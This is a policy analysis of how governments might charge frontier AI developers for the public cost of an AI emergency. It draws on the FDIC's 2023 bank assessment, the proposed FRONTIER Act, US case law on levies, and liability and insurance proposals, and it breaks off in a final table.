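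An order to stop a model could cause large losses without any physical damage. The FRONTIER Act would allow such orders, with the first lasting up to 45 days. Suppose a developer sells $40 million a day of access to the model and spends 30% of that on running it. Over 45 days it would lose $1.8 billion in sales and save $540 million in running costs, for a net loss of $1.26 billion. If half its customers switched to one of its older models with the same prices and running costs, the loss would be $630 million. Officials could see the developer's sales before the order, but they would have to estimate what it would have sold without the order, and the developer would have an incentive to make that estimate high.

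Governments have little reason to compensate a developer whose own model caused the danger. If an industry levy funded the compensation, competitors would be paying the developer for the consequences of its mistake. The FDIC paid the shareholders of the two failed banks nothing. Customers have a better claim. A clinic that built its appointment system on the model, for example, did nothing wrong and may have to spend $200,000 moving to another model.

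Governments might have very little time to prepare. A software vendor's newsletter, *OpenAI lost $38 billion. Washington pulled a frontier model* (2026), reported that the US government had given the frontier developer Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its best models. A newsletter is weak evidence, but a real emergency could well require an order that fast.

### Public backing for AI companies' borrowing

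Most of the public argument about government money for AI has been about loans and guarantees. On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private investors and perhaps governments to help finance its data centres. She described a government "backstop", meaning a guarantee that would make loans cheaper and let the company borrow more against the same assets. She soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its commitments and that the word had muddied her point.

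David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that he did not think anyone had really been asking for one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it got things wrong. He put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Its annualised revenue was expected to be a little above $20 billion at the end of 2025. He said OpenAI had, however, discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the United States.

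Altman also distinguished a disaster from a bailout. He had recently told the economist Tyler Cowen that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He later explained that he meant events only a government could deal with, such as a huge cyberattack on critical infrastructure, not an AI company's debts. On this view, the public would cover part of the response and the harm to victims, but not lenders' losses.

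OpenAI had already asked for a different kind of help in a letter to the White House dated 27 October 2025, proposing that a 35% tax credit for chip manufacturing be extended to AI servers and data centres. The credit would be worth $3.5 billion on $10 billion of servers. The Treasury would bear that cost whether or not the company survived, whereas a guarantee costs nothing until the borrower defaults.

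Some public lending has since supported AI indirectly. Later that November the US Department of Energy agreed to lend $1 billion to Constellation, an electricity company, to restart the reactor at Three Mile Island that the 1979 accident did not damage. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power, partly for its data centres. But the Department's main risk is that Constellation cannot repay. No US agency appears to have guaranteed a frontier developer's own debts.

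Sacks's argument is convincing for customers, who can usually switch to another model, but much less so for lenders. If a developer defaulted on $100 billion of data-centre loans held equally by ten banks, and the banks recovered half, each would lose $5 billion however good the surviving models were. The United States had thousands of other banks in March 2023, but the government still intervened because it feared that the panic would spread. An AI emergency could also hurt every developer at once if customers stopped trusting all of them.

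A safety emergency could become a financial one. According to the same newsletter, OpenAI's audited accounts showed a loss of $38.5 billion. A company losing that much money depends on new funding, and a serious accident could scare off investors just when the company had to pay for the clean-up.

The government might then want to keep the company alive even if it was at fault. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that a failing developer might be uniquely able to prevent further harm, and that its staff and assets could end up with less scrupulous owners, including foreign competitors. The risk of the wrong owner also makes a rescue harder to price. The FDIC can usually sell a failed bank's loans to the highest bidder, but a government could not safely do that with a model that helps people make weapons. A levy would have to cover the money the government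 gave up by restricting the sale.

### How large the bill could be

Friedman uses Hurricane Katrina and the Covid-19 pandemic to argue that no single AI firm could pay for the worst disasters. The table lists them alongside the 2023 bank assessment.

| Reference point | Amount | Compared with the 2023 assessment | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage threshold in the FRONTIER Act | $1 billion | about one-seventeenth | Property damage in one incident |
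| Special assessment after the 2023 bank failures | $16.7 billion | the same | The FDIC's estimated loss from protecting uninsured depositors |
| Hurricane Katrina | $125 billion | 7.5 times | Estimated damage, whoever paid for it |
| Covid-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | about 960 times | Estimated cost to the whole country |

The larger figures include losses that governments would not cover. Insurers and owners bore part of the damage from Katrina. The $16 trillion matches a 2020 estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers, in which lost output made up a little under half of the total. The rest was the value they placed on early deaths, lasting illness and poorer mental health. No government would repay all of that, so no levy needs to recover all of it. But if the public share of a comparable disaster were only 1%, it would still be $160 billion, almost ten times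 what the banks had to repay.

The government would also get less of its money back. In 2023 the failed banks' assets covered most of what the FDIC had to repay, but spending on hospitals, emergency crews and payments to victims leaves the government no assets to sell. Unless the developer responsible could pay, other firms or taxpayers would have to cover nearly all of the cost.

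## The legal power to charge AI developers

No American official can currently charge AI developers for the cost of an AI emergency. The FDIC could charge banks after the 2023 bank failures because Congress had ordered the recovery and specified who would pay in a 1991 law, which it extended to bank holding companies in 2009. If extremists used an AI model to help start an epidemic and an agency spent $2 billion fighting it, the agency would have no such claim on AI developers in general.

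The government might not have a claim on the developer at fault. American courts often refuse to make a wrongdoer pay for emergency services unless a statute requires it, because taxpayers already fund those services for everyone. In 1983 a federal appeals court applied this rule to reject a claim by the city of Flagstaff, Arizona, against a railway for the cost of an evacuation after an accident involving tank cars of flammable gas. Congress changed the rule for oil spills and hazardous waste, but not for AI. The Stafford Act, which governs federal disaster aid, makes anyone who intentionally causes a disaster liable for the government's reasonable costs. The extremists would owe the $2 billion under that law, but a developer that had carelessly released the model probably would not.

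### Fees and taxes

Agencies can charge for some things without a new law. The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952 lets them set fees for services to particular people or firms, such as processing a licence. In 1970 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, relied on this law to charge cable television systems 30 cents a year per subscriber. The FCC wanted the industry to cover the full cost of its own regulation.

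The Supreme Court rejected that approach in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974). It reasoned that a fee pays for something the payer seeks and benefits from, whereas much of a regulator's work protects the public. Making an industry pay for the public's benefit looks like a tax, and the Court would not assume that Congress had given an agency the power to tax. In a companion case, it held that the 1952 law did not let the regulator of electricity and gas companies charge whole industries for general oversight.

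If the Commerce Department spent $5 million testing a model at the developer's request, it could probably charge that developer the $5 million under the 1952 law. If it spent $200 million containing an attack by one company's model, it could not divide that cost among the other developers, even if its quick response had saved them from losing customers. An emergency levy therefore needs its own statute.

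The distinction between a fee and a tax matters much less once Congress has passed a law authorising the charge. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), pipeline companies objected to a charge that paid for federal safety inspections. They argued that it was really a tax, and that Congress had to set taxes more precisely than fees. The Court unanimously disagreed and applied the same test to both. Congress had also capped the total charge at 105% of the programme's budget and allowed the government to spend the money only on pipeline safety.

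The distinction still affects how Congress passes the law. The Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to start in the House of Representatives. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Court held that this rule did not apply to a charge on convicted criminals that went mainly to a fund for crime victims, because the money supported a particular programme rather than the government in general. By the same reasoning, a bill imposing a levy solely for an AI emergency fund could probably start in the Senate.

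Congress also has to allow the spending. Officials must normally pay money they receive into the Treasury, and they can't spend it until Congress appropriates it. If a law let the Commerce Department collect $500 million from developers but did not mention spending it, the department couldn't use that money in the next emergency without an appropriation. The FDIC can spend from its Deposit Insurance Fund without asking Congress each time.

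### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Congress can't fix the total of an emergency levy because nobody knows the cost in advance, so it has to let an agency set the rate. The law hands over too much of Congress's power if it doesn't give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court has rarely found that a law fails this test.

The Court applied this test to an industry levy in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural health care. To set the rate, the FCC divides the expected cost of the subsidies by the companies' expected revenue from interstate and international calls every three months. If the subsidies will cost $2 billion and the companies expect $6 billion of revenue, each company pays a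 third of its revenue from those calls. The actual rate was above 35% in 2025, and companies usually add the charge to their customers' bills.

Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, objected that Congress had set neither a rate nor a maximum. The Court upheld the levy by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion relied on the word "sufficient" in the statute, which she read as requiring the FCC to collect enough to pay for the subsidies and no more. Congress had also described what the subsidies were for. She added that requiring a numerical maximum would achieve little, since Congress could set an absurdly high number. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in dissent, regarded the charge as a tax whose size Congress itself should have limited.

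This ruling makes it easier to defend a law that copies the FDIC's power. A law requiring an agency to recover the government's reasonable costs of responding to a declared AI emergency would limit the total in much the same way as the telephone law does. A law that let the agency collect whatever it thought useful for AI safety would be much easier to challenge, because that aim would not limit the amount. Three justices wanted stricter limits than the majority required, so a maximum in the statute would be sensible protection in case a future Court agrees with them.

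### What a president can do without Congress

A president facing an AI emergency might prefer not to wait for a new law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from most countries.

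The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. The government had relied on the president's power under a 1977 law to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this did not include the power to tax them. He reasoned that Congress normally says so and sets limits when it allows a president to impose tariffs, and that no president had read the law this way before. Roberts and two other justices also thought that such an economically important power required clear authorisation from Congress, while the three liberal justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case.

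The case for an emergency charge on AI developers would be weaker still. The 1977 law concerns foreign threats and foreign interests, and the largest developers are American companies. Other emergency laws provide little support for such a charge. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president require companies to put government orders first, but the government pays for what it orders.

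Congress can give a president the power to raise money in an emergency. The Trade Act of 1974 allows a surcharge of up to 15% on imports for 150 days when the country has serious balance-of-payments problems. A similar clause for AI might allow a charge of up to 2% of developers' revenue for a year, which would raise up to $2 billion from an industry with $100 billion of annual revenue.

The tariff case also shows the risk of collecting a charge before establishing the legal authority for it. The government had collected more than $130 billion, and the Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide on refunds.

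### Charging for the past

If Congress waits until after an emergency to impose a levy, it may want to charge developers according to what they did beforehand. The Constitution allows this within limits, but the limits are unclear.

In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), Eastern challenged a 1992 law that made it pay for the health care of retired coal miners. Eastern had stopped mining coal in 1965, but the government charged it for more than 1,000 people who had worked for it. The bill exceeded $5 million for the first year, and the total might have reached $50 million to $100 million. The coal industry had promised miners lifetime health care only in the 1970s, after Eastern had left.

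Five justices found the charge unconstitutional but disagreed about why. Four regarded it as a taking of property without compensation, because it put a severe burden on a few companies that could not have expected it, and the burden was out of proportion to their part in the problem. The fifth, Anthony Kennedy, thought that the law had taken no specific property but was too unfair because it reached so far back. The four dissenters agreed with him that it was not a taking but considered the charge fair. Lower courts have therefore found it hard to extend the ruling and have continued to make companies pay for waste they dumped before Superfund existed.

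Shorter periods are much safer. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the Court allowed Congress to change an estate tax rule with effect from about 14 months earlier. Suppose an AI emergency happens in 2028 and Congress passes a levy the following year:

- A charge of 1% on developers' revenue from 2030 onwards would be an ordinary tax on future business.
- A charge on their revenue in 2028 would reach back about a year, much as in *Carlton*.
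- A $500 million bill for a company that had trained its last model in 2024 would look a lot like the charge on Eastern.

The reason Congress gives may matter too. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), the Court let Congress charge coal companies for the lung disease of miners who had left the industry before the law passed. It doubted that Congress could justify the charge as a punishment or deterrent, since the companies might not have known of the danger at the time. But it accepted the charge as a way to spread the cost to those who had profited from the miners' work. A charge for past conduct is therefore easier to defend if Congress bases it on the benefit firms received rather than on fault.

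The FDIC's 2023 assessment was also based on a past date, but banks had known since 1991 that they might have to pay for a rescue, so the date affected only how much each bank owed. AI developers would have no such warning unless Congress passed a law authorizing such a charge before the emergency.

### What the FRONTIER Act would collect

The FRONTIER Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives received in July 2026, would not provide that warning. Its only charge on developers is an annual registration fee. A frontier developer would have to register if it and its affiliates had earned more than $50 million over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The fees would have to be "sufficient to offset the expenses" of the registration scheme, wording close to what the Supreme Court approved for the telephone levy. If the scheme cost $2 million a year and eight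 developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $250,000.

The fee is small, but the bill enforces it strictly. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model until it has paid, and it faces a penalty of $10,000 for each day it is late. Congress could turn the fee into an emergency levy with a fairly short amendment, because the bill already specifies the payers, the collector and the sanction. As it stands, the fee would not even cover the officials who handle incident reports or emergency orders.

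Those orders are the bill's main response to an emergency. If the Secretary of Commerce preliminarily determines that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, he can suspend or restrict it for up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. He can renew it for up to 90 days at a time if he makes a new finding. An order normally also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not escape it by retraining.

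The bill contains no fund, no compensation for the customers of a suspended model, and no way to recover what the government spends. A developer that breaks an emergency order could owe up to $10 million a day, or up to $450 million if it ignored a provisional order for the full 45 days. Anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order could also go to prison for up to ten years. But a developer that obeyed at once would owe nothing, even if its model had already cost the government $5 billion. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes the penalties but omits the registration fee.

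The bill might also prevent officials from improvising a charge. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to suspend, restrict or place conditions on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The president could not, for example, make a developer pay $1 billion into a relief fund before restarting its model. The Secretary could not easily do so either, because he would have to lift an order once the risk had passed, even if the developer had not paid.

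States would have more room to charge developers. The original bill stops them from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. A state levy to recover the cost of an emergency does not obviously fall into any of these areas, although developers would probably argue that it does.

### Where the bill stands

The bill has made little formal progress. The U.S. House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December on a package that included the bill (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections.

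Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. It would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to press reports summarised in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The changes described in the roundup concern state laws, incident reports and audits of AI systems that help to build new models, and do not include a levy.

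If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but notes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, also combines powers with penalties. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's account of the bill, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch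 Bill* (2026), mentions no fee or fund.

### Other charges on AI and technology companies

Lawmakers have proposed or adopted several other charges, but none pays for an emergency:

| Charge | Status | Who pays | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act registration fee | Proposed in the House | Large frontier developers | The registration scheme |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | The state's AI oversight office |
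| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Proposed in the Senate | Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts | Payments to the public and better living standards |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Passed by the House, blocked in the Senate | Data centres above 100 megawatts | The grid upgrades they need |
| EU supervisory fee | In force | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users a month in the EU | The European Commission's supervision of them |

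New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The office that oversees these developers is in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. The office appears to recover its running costs similarly from large frontier developers. These charges would pay for staff every year, whether or not anything went wrong, but not for hospitals or repairs after an attack.

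Federal lawmakers have not settled who should pay for this kind of routine work. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the *Great American AI Act*, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The money would come from the federal budget, so taxpayers would fund the testing, while developers would pay for their own registration.

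The most ambitious proposal is U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The bill would impose an excise tax on "systemically important" AI companies, including chip makers, data centres and robotics firms as well as model developers. They would pay in new shares instead of cash, issuing enough to give the government half of each company. A company with 1 billion shares would issue another 1 billion to the government, which would reduce a 10% investor's stake to 5%. If the company later gave its staff 10 million shares, it would owe the government 10 million more.

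A public fund would hold the shares, and Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, after administrative costs. If the shares were worth $500 billion, that would be about $25 billion a year. The bill reserves the money for direct payments to Americans and for basic needs such as health care and housing. Congress could perhaps classify payments to victims of an AI disaster this way, but it would have to vote on them first. The bill also bans using the fund to rescue any insolvent firm, so the fund could not support an AI company's debts as the government supported bank debt in 2008.

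The charge looks legally weaker than an ordinary levy because it is half of a company's ownership, whatever the company earned or did. Shareholders would probably argue that it was a taking, or a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. Since the money is for broad public purposes, the tax bill would probably have to start in the House.

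Data-centre charges have more support. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026, but Senate Democrats later blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill would only direct state regulators to consider making large data centres pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Such a charge is closer to a price than to an industry levy. If a data centre needs a $400 million power line, its owner pays for it, and nobody has to decide how much its competitors should contribute.

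The EU's supervisory fee has run into trouble over how the Commission calculated it. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to pay for the Commission's supervision of them. The Commission divides its costs largely by each service's number of users. If supervision costs €50 million and a platform has a tenth of all the users counted, it owes €5 million before any reduction.

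Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and the EU's General Court ruled for them on 10 September 2025. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the decisions that billed each company. The court considered the method an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a type of general rule that the European Parliament and national governments can block. The court did not object to charging platforms for their own supervision, and it kept the fees in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

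Meta had also complained about the fee's limit of 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. A platform that makes a profit of €10 billion pays at most €5 million, and one that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. The other platforms have to cover more of the cost. A similar limit would work badly for frontier AI, because a developer that lost $38.5 billion in a year, as OpenAI reportedly did, would owe nothing.

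## Designing a levy on frontier AI developers

A law that charged AI developers for an emergency would have to specify which of them pay, how much each owes, and who covers the share of a firm that has run out of money. The closest existing proposal is shared residual liability, which the law student Ben Gil Friedman set out in October 2025. It would cover the damages that victims could win in court, not the government's spending. But like the bank assessment of 2023, it would make firms that did nothing wrong pay for one that did.

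### Shared residual liability

Friedman argues that frontier developers spend too little on safety, partly because they are judgment-proof. A developer that could pay at most $50 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $50 billion or $500 billion. Competition makes this worse, because a firm that moves staff and computing power from improving its models to making them safe may fall behind rivals that do not. Regulators are also slow and know less about the models than the firms do. If a rule covers only models above a certain size, developers may build smaller ones that are just as dangerous before officials can change the rule.

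He models his remedy on the state guaranty associations for insurers. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay the damages in full, the other frontier developers would pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each was. Suppose a developer owed $30 billion and could pay only $12 billion. Three others that accounted for 50%, 30% and 20% of the rest of the industry's risk would owe $9 billion, $5.4 billion and $3.6 billion.

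Clearly, no single firm could pay for a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, but this has become less obvious for smaller disasters. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $107.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina's $125 billion would be about 8% of that value. But the shares of a company whose model had just caused such a disaster would probably be worth much less. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised to spend $900.9 billion on long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, so its suppliers would compete with victims for whatever money was left.

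Friedman suggests estimating each firm's riskiness from the computing power it uses, its revenue from AI products, and the number of parameters in its models, which are the internal values that training adjusts. He compares this with the FDIC's risk-based premiums and expects firms to become safer to reduce what they owe. But all three inputs measure size, so a firm that halved its chance of an accident by testing its models more thoroughly would owe as much as before. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, criticises the fees that the US government charged nuclear operators for similar reasons. Each fee was the plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed number, so operators could not lower it by running the plant more carefully.

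### When the other firms would start to pay

Sharing the cost of accidents could make each developer more careless. Friedman's simplest answer is to charge the others only after the responsible firm has used up all its assets. He also considers charging them earlier, in case a failing developer is worth keeping in business. The table applies his options to the developer that owes $30 billion and could pay $12 billion. The $10 billion and the one-half are invented.

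| When the others start to pay | The responsible firm pays | The other developers pay |
|---|---|---|
| When its money runs out | $12 billion | $18 billion |
| When damages pass a fixed sum, such as $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| When it has paid a set share of what it could afford, such as half | $6 billion | $24 billion |
| When an official decides | Varies | Varies |

If the responsible firm kept some of its money, it would have less reason to be careful. Friedman would therefore let the government treat other firms' payments as loans that the responsible firm must repay, and deny it public grants and legal protections. He adds that moral hazard already exists, because a firm that can lose only $12 billion takes risks at its victims' expense. Shared liability would shift those risks to its rivals, who would then have more reason to restrain it.

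That is a fair account of who would bear the cost. But developers, like insurers, can do little to restrain a competitor without access to its work, even if they have a reason to.

The proposal also depends on a court holding the first firm liable, as Friedman acknowledges. If courts rarely did so, the other firms would have little to fear. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that lawsuits are an inadequate way to govern frontier AI and in some respects make matters worse. He wants government or independent experts to have the power to investigate and reduce the risks beforehand. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would go further and protect developers from liability for customers' misuse of their models if they accepted oversight by a government-authorised private body. If extremists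 then used a certified developer's model to start an epidemic, there might be no damages for its rivals to share, although the government would still have spent money on the response.

### Making developers strictly liable

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, proposes making lawsuits against frontier developers easier to win. Its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make a developer pay damages for any catastrophic harm its model caused, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Courts already apply this standard, called strict liability, to activities such as blasting. The bill covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does at least $1 billion of property damage, in one event or over 12 months.

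Victims could also collect the full amount from any developer that helped build the model. Suppose one company trained a model, another modified it, and the modified model caused $3 billion of damage. If the second company was 40% responsible but had only $200 million, the victims could recover the other $2.8 billion from the first. Rivals that had nothing to do with the model would owe nothing. If both companies went bankrupt, the victims would still not be fully compensated, so strict liability does not solve the judgment-proof problem.

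The case for strict liability is stronger for everyday accidents than for catastrophes. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues that manufacturers and businesses using AI should pay for the physical injuries it causes, regardless of fault, partly because injuries from, say, self-driving cars happen one at a time, so firms can insure against them. That reason doesn't extend to an AI-assisted epidemic, which would harm many people at once. Using an economic model, Chen similarly finds that liability can make ordinary AI products safer, but that rules limiting extreme risks directly may work better than lawsuits.

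### Insurance from private firms and from the government

Another way to secure the money is to require developers to buy insurance. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as its model, where one pool of insurers covers the operators' liability to the public. Trout expects developers to underestimate catastrophic risks, so a voluntary scheme would attract too few of them. He also expects insurers to fund safety research and enforce safety codes, because a single disaster could cost them so much. Insurers in a competitive market may not fund research that also helps their rivals, but a single pool would keep the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues more generally that insurance can reduce harm when policyholders would otherwise be judgment-proof.

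Insurance has little effect unless developers are liable for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this objection to a draft report for California that had suggested insurance alone could make developers bear their costs. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so a developer that victims cannot sue has nothing to insure. A government could still require insurance for its own response costs, but it would first have to make developers liable for them.

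Private insurers could not cover the largest disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends layers of coverage like those in the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents, in which private insurers pay first, the industry next, and the government last. It argues that the government could demand something in return for promising to cover the excess. The act is a weaker precedent than this suggests, because it commits Congress only to consider further compensation once the industry's money has run out.

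Trout's other proposal would make the government the insurer. Developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based on its computing power and risk. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, surveyed regularly, would estimate how likely each one is. If the experts put the chance of a $16.7 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000, a fair fee would be $16.7 million, or $167 million if they put it at 1 in 100.

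Developers would take part in the survey, although they would prefer low estimates. Trout would reward respondents whose answers were more common than the group had predicted. For example, if respondents expected 20% of the group to call a run dangerous and 30% did, those who called it dangerous would earn a reward. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly if each expects most of the others to do the same. The agency could remove the conflict of interest by ignoring a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee.

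The survey might lead experts to give honest estimates, but those estimates could still be wrong. There have been too few AI disasters to check whether the odds are closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and the fee would be ten times higher at 1 in 100. Trout would also spend the fees on safety research, partly by matching developers' contributions to projects that several of them support. That may be a good use of the money, but taxpayers would then have to provide the cash when a disaster happened.

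### A levy on the FDIC's pattern

Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, proposed guarantee funds modelled on bank schemes. The funds would compensate people harmed by AI systems in ways nobody could have foreseen, since such victims might lose in court. Developers would have to join and pay in advance according to their risk. Erdélyi and Erdélyi saw little need for charges after the event because they thought a crisis large enough to empty the funds was very unlikely, though they accepted that this could change.

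A levy modeled on the FDIC's 2023 assessment would instead repay the government for money it had already spent. Nobody appears to have published such a design for AI. The illustration in the table takes its structure from the bank assessment and its payers from the FRONTIER Act, but the deduction, the cap and the minimum cost are invented.

| Choice | Bank assessment of 2023 | Illustrative AI levy |
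|---|---|---|
| Payers | Insured banks | Large frontier developers, counted together with their affiliates |
| Base | Uninsured deposits above $5 billion | AI revenue above $5 billion a year |
| Base date | 31 December 2022 | The four quarters before the emergency |
| Trigger | A rescue under the systemic risk exception | A written finding by the Commerce and Treasury Secretaries, and at least $500 million of unrecovered public cost |
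| Cap | None on the total | 5% of the base a year, for up to five years |
| True-up | Credits against premiums, or a final charge | Cash refunds with interest, or a final charge within the cap |

**Payers.** The FRONTIER Act applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Rep. Trahan's office. It would require "large" developers to register, and it sets a higher tier of "very large" developers, which have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. A levy on very large developers alone would create a jump in liability at the threshold, since a company that had spent $9.9 billion would owe nothing. Under the illustrative levy, a large developer with $6 billion of annual AI revenue would pay on $1 billion of it, and one with $4 billion would owe nothing. Counting affiliates together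 would stop a company from avoiding the levy by training its models in one subsidiary and selling them through another.

**Base.** Revenue is the easiest of the three possible bases to check at a company that sells only AI, but a company with other products could hide its AI revenue. Suppose a company sells office software to 100 million subscribers for $20 a month, then adds an AI assistant and raises the price to $25. The increase brings in $6 billion a year, but the company could claim that it was charging more for better security. Companies that sell only AI may also count revenue differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company that keeps $20, one developer might record $100 and another $80.

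AI spending would be harder to hide, because much of it goes to chip makers and cloud companies that keep their own accounts, but a developer could still describe training as ordinary research. If Congress exempted safety work, as it probably should, developers would classify as much of their research as possible as safety work. A charge on spending would also fall heavily on new firms that had not yet earned anything.

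Training compute comes closer to measuring what a model can do, but it becomes outdated quickly as a measure. Ball pointed out that rules based on the first stage of training missed the reasoning models that developers improved mainly in later stages. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting substantial later changes. Ball also estimated that training methods become around 400% more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match this year's 10²⁶-operation model next year with a fifth of the computing, and fall well below the threshold. Trout's fee would adjust for efficiency, but officials would have to estimate the adjustment.

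Revenue seems the best of the three for an emergency levy, because it reflects how much a firm has earned from the activity that caused the cost and, to some extent, what it can pay. It is a poor measure of danger, so regulators would have to address that through safety rules or penalties on the firm at fault.

The two Secretaries would have to find that a frontier model had materially contributed to an emergency of the size the FRONTIER Act describes. The government would then try to recover its costs from the responsible developer and charge other developers only for the shortfall. The lawsuits could take years, so officials would bill the estimated shortfall and adjust it later, as the FDIC did while it fought Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company. Unlike shared residual liability, the levy would work even if investigators never learned whose model the attackers had used. Officials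 might spend too freely if others were paying, so an independent auditor should check which costs the emergency caused.

Without a cap on the levy, investors in every developer would have to guess how much the worst disaster could cost the company. A cap of 5% of sales a year would be close to the annual limit for nuclear operators, which is about 6% of sales for a reactor that earns $400 million a year. Taxpayers would bear any cost above the cap.

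The base date should be in the past, as in 2023, but for AI it has to be recent. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times that of a year earlier. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled over the year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Charging on 2025 revenue rather than 2026 revenue would therefore have shifted much of the bill from Anthropic to OpenAI. A developer that entered the market after the emergency would owe nothing.

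If the levy raised more than the intervention cost, the government would have to return the excess in cash, because AI developers pay no insurance premium that it could reduce instead. If their only regular charge were a registration fee of $250,000 a year, a $10 million credit against it would take 40 years to use up.

### What the levy could raise

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and an unnamed source cited by The Straits Times put OpenAI's at about $10 billion. Neither figure is audited. At that rate, the two companies' combined revenue would be about $108 billion a year. This may be too low, since Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $81 billion by the end of October. Before OpenAI's third-quarter figure came out, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, which is hard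 to reconcile with $10 billion in a quarter.

The table spreads four possible public costs over two years and compares them with revenue of $108 billion and $135 billion. The last column applies the illustrative cap. After each company's $5 billion deduction, the base is about $98 billion, so the cap limits the levy to $4.9 billion a year and $24.5 billion in total. Other payers, such as Google, would reduce each company's share.

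| Public cost | Charge per year over two years | Share of $108 billion | Share of $135 billion | Recovered under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
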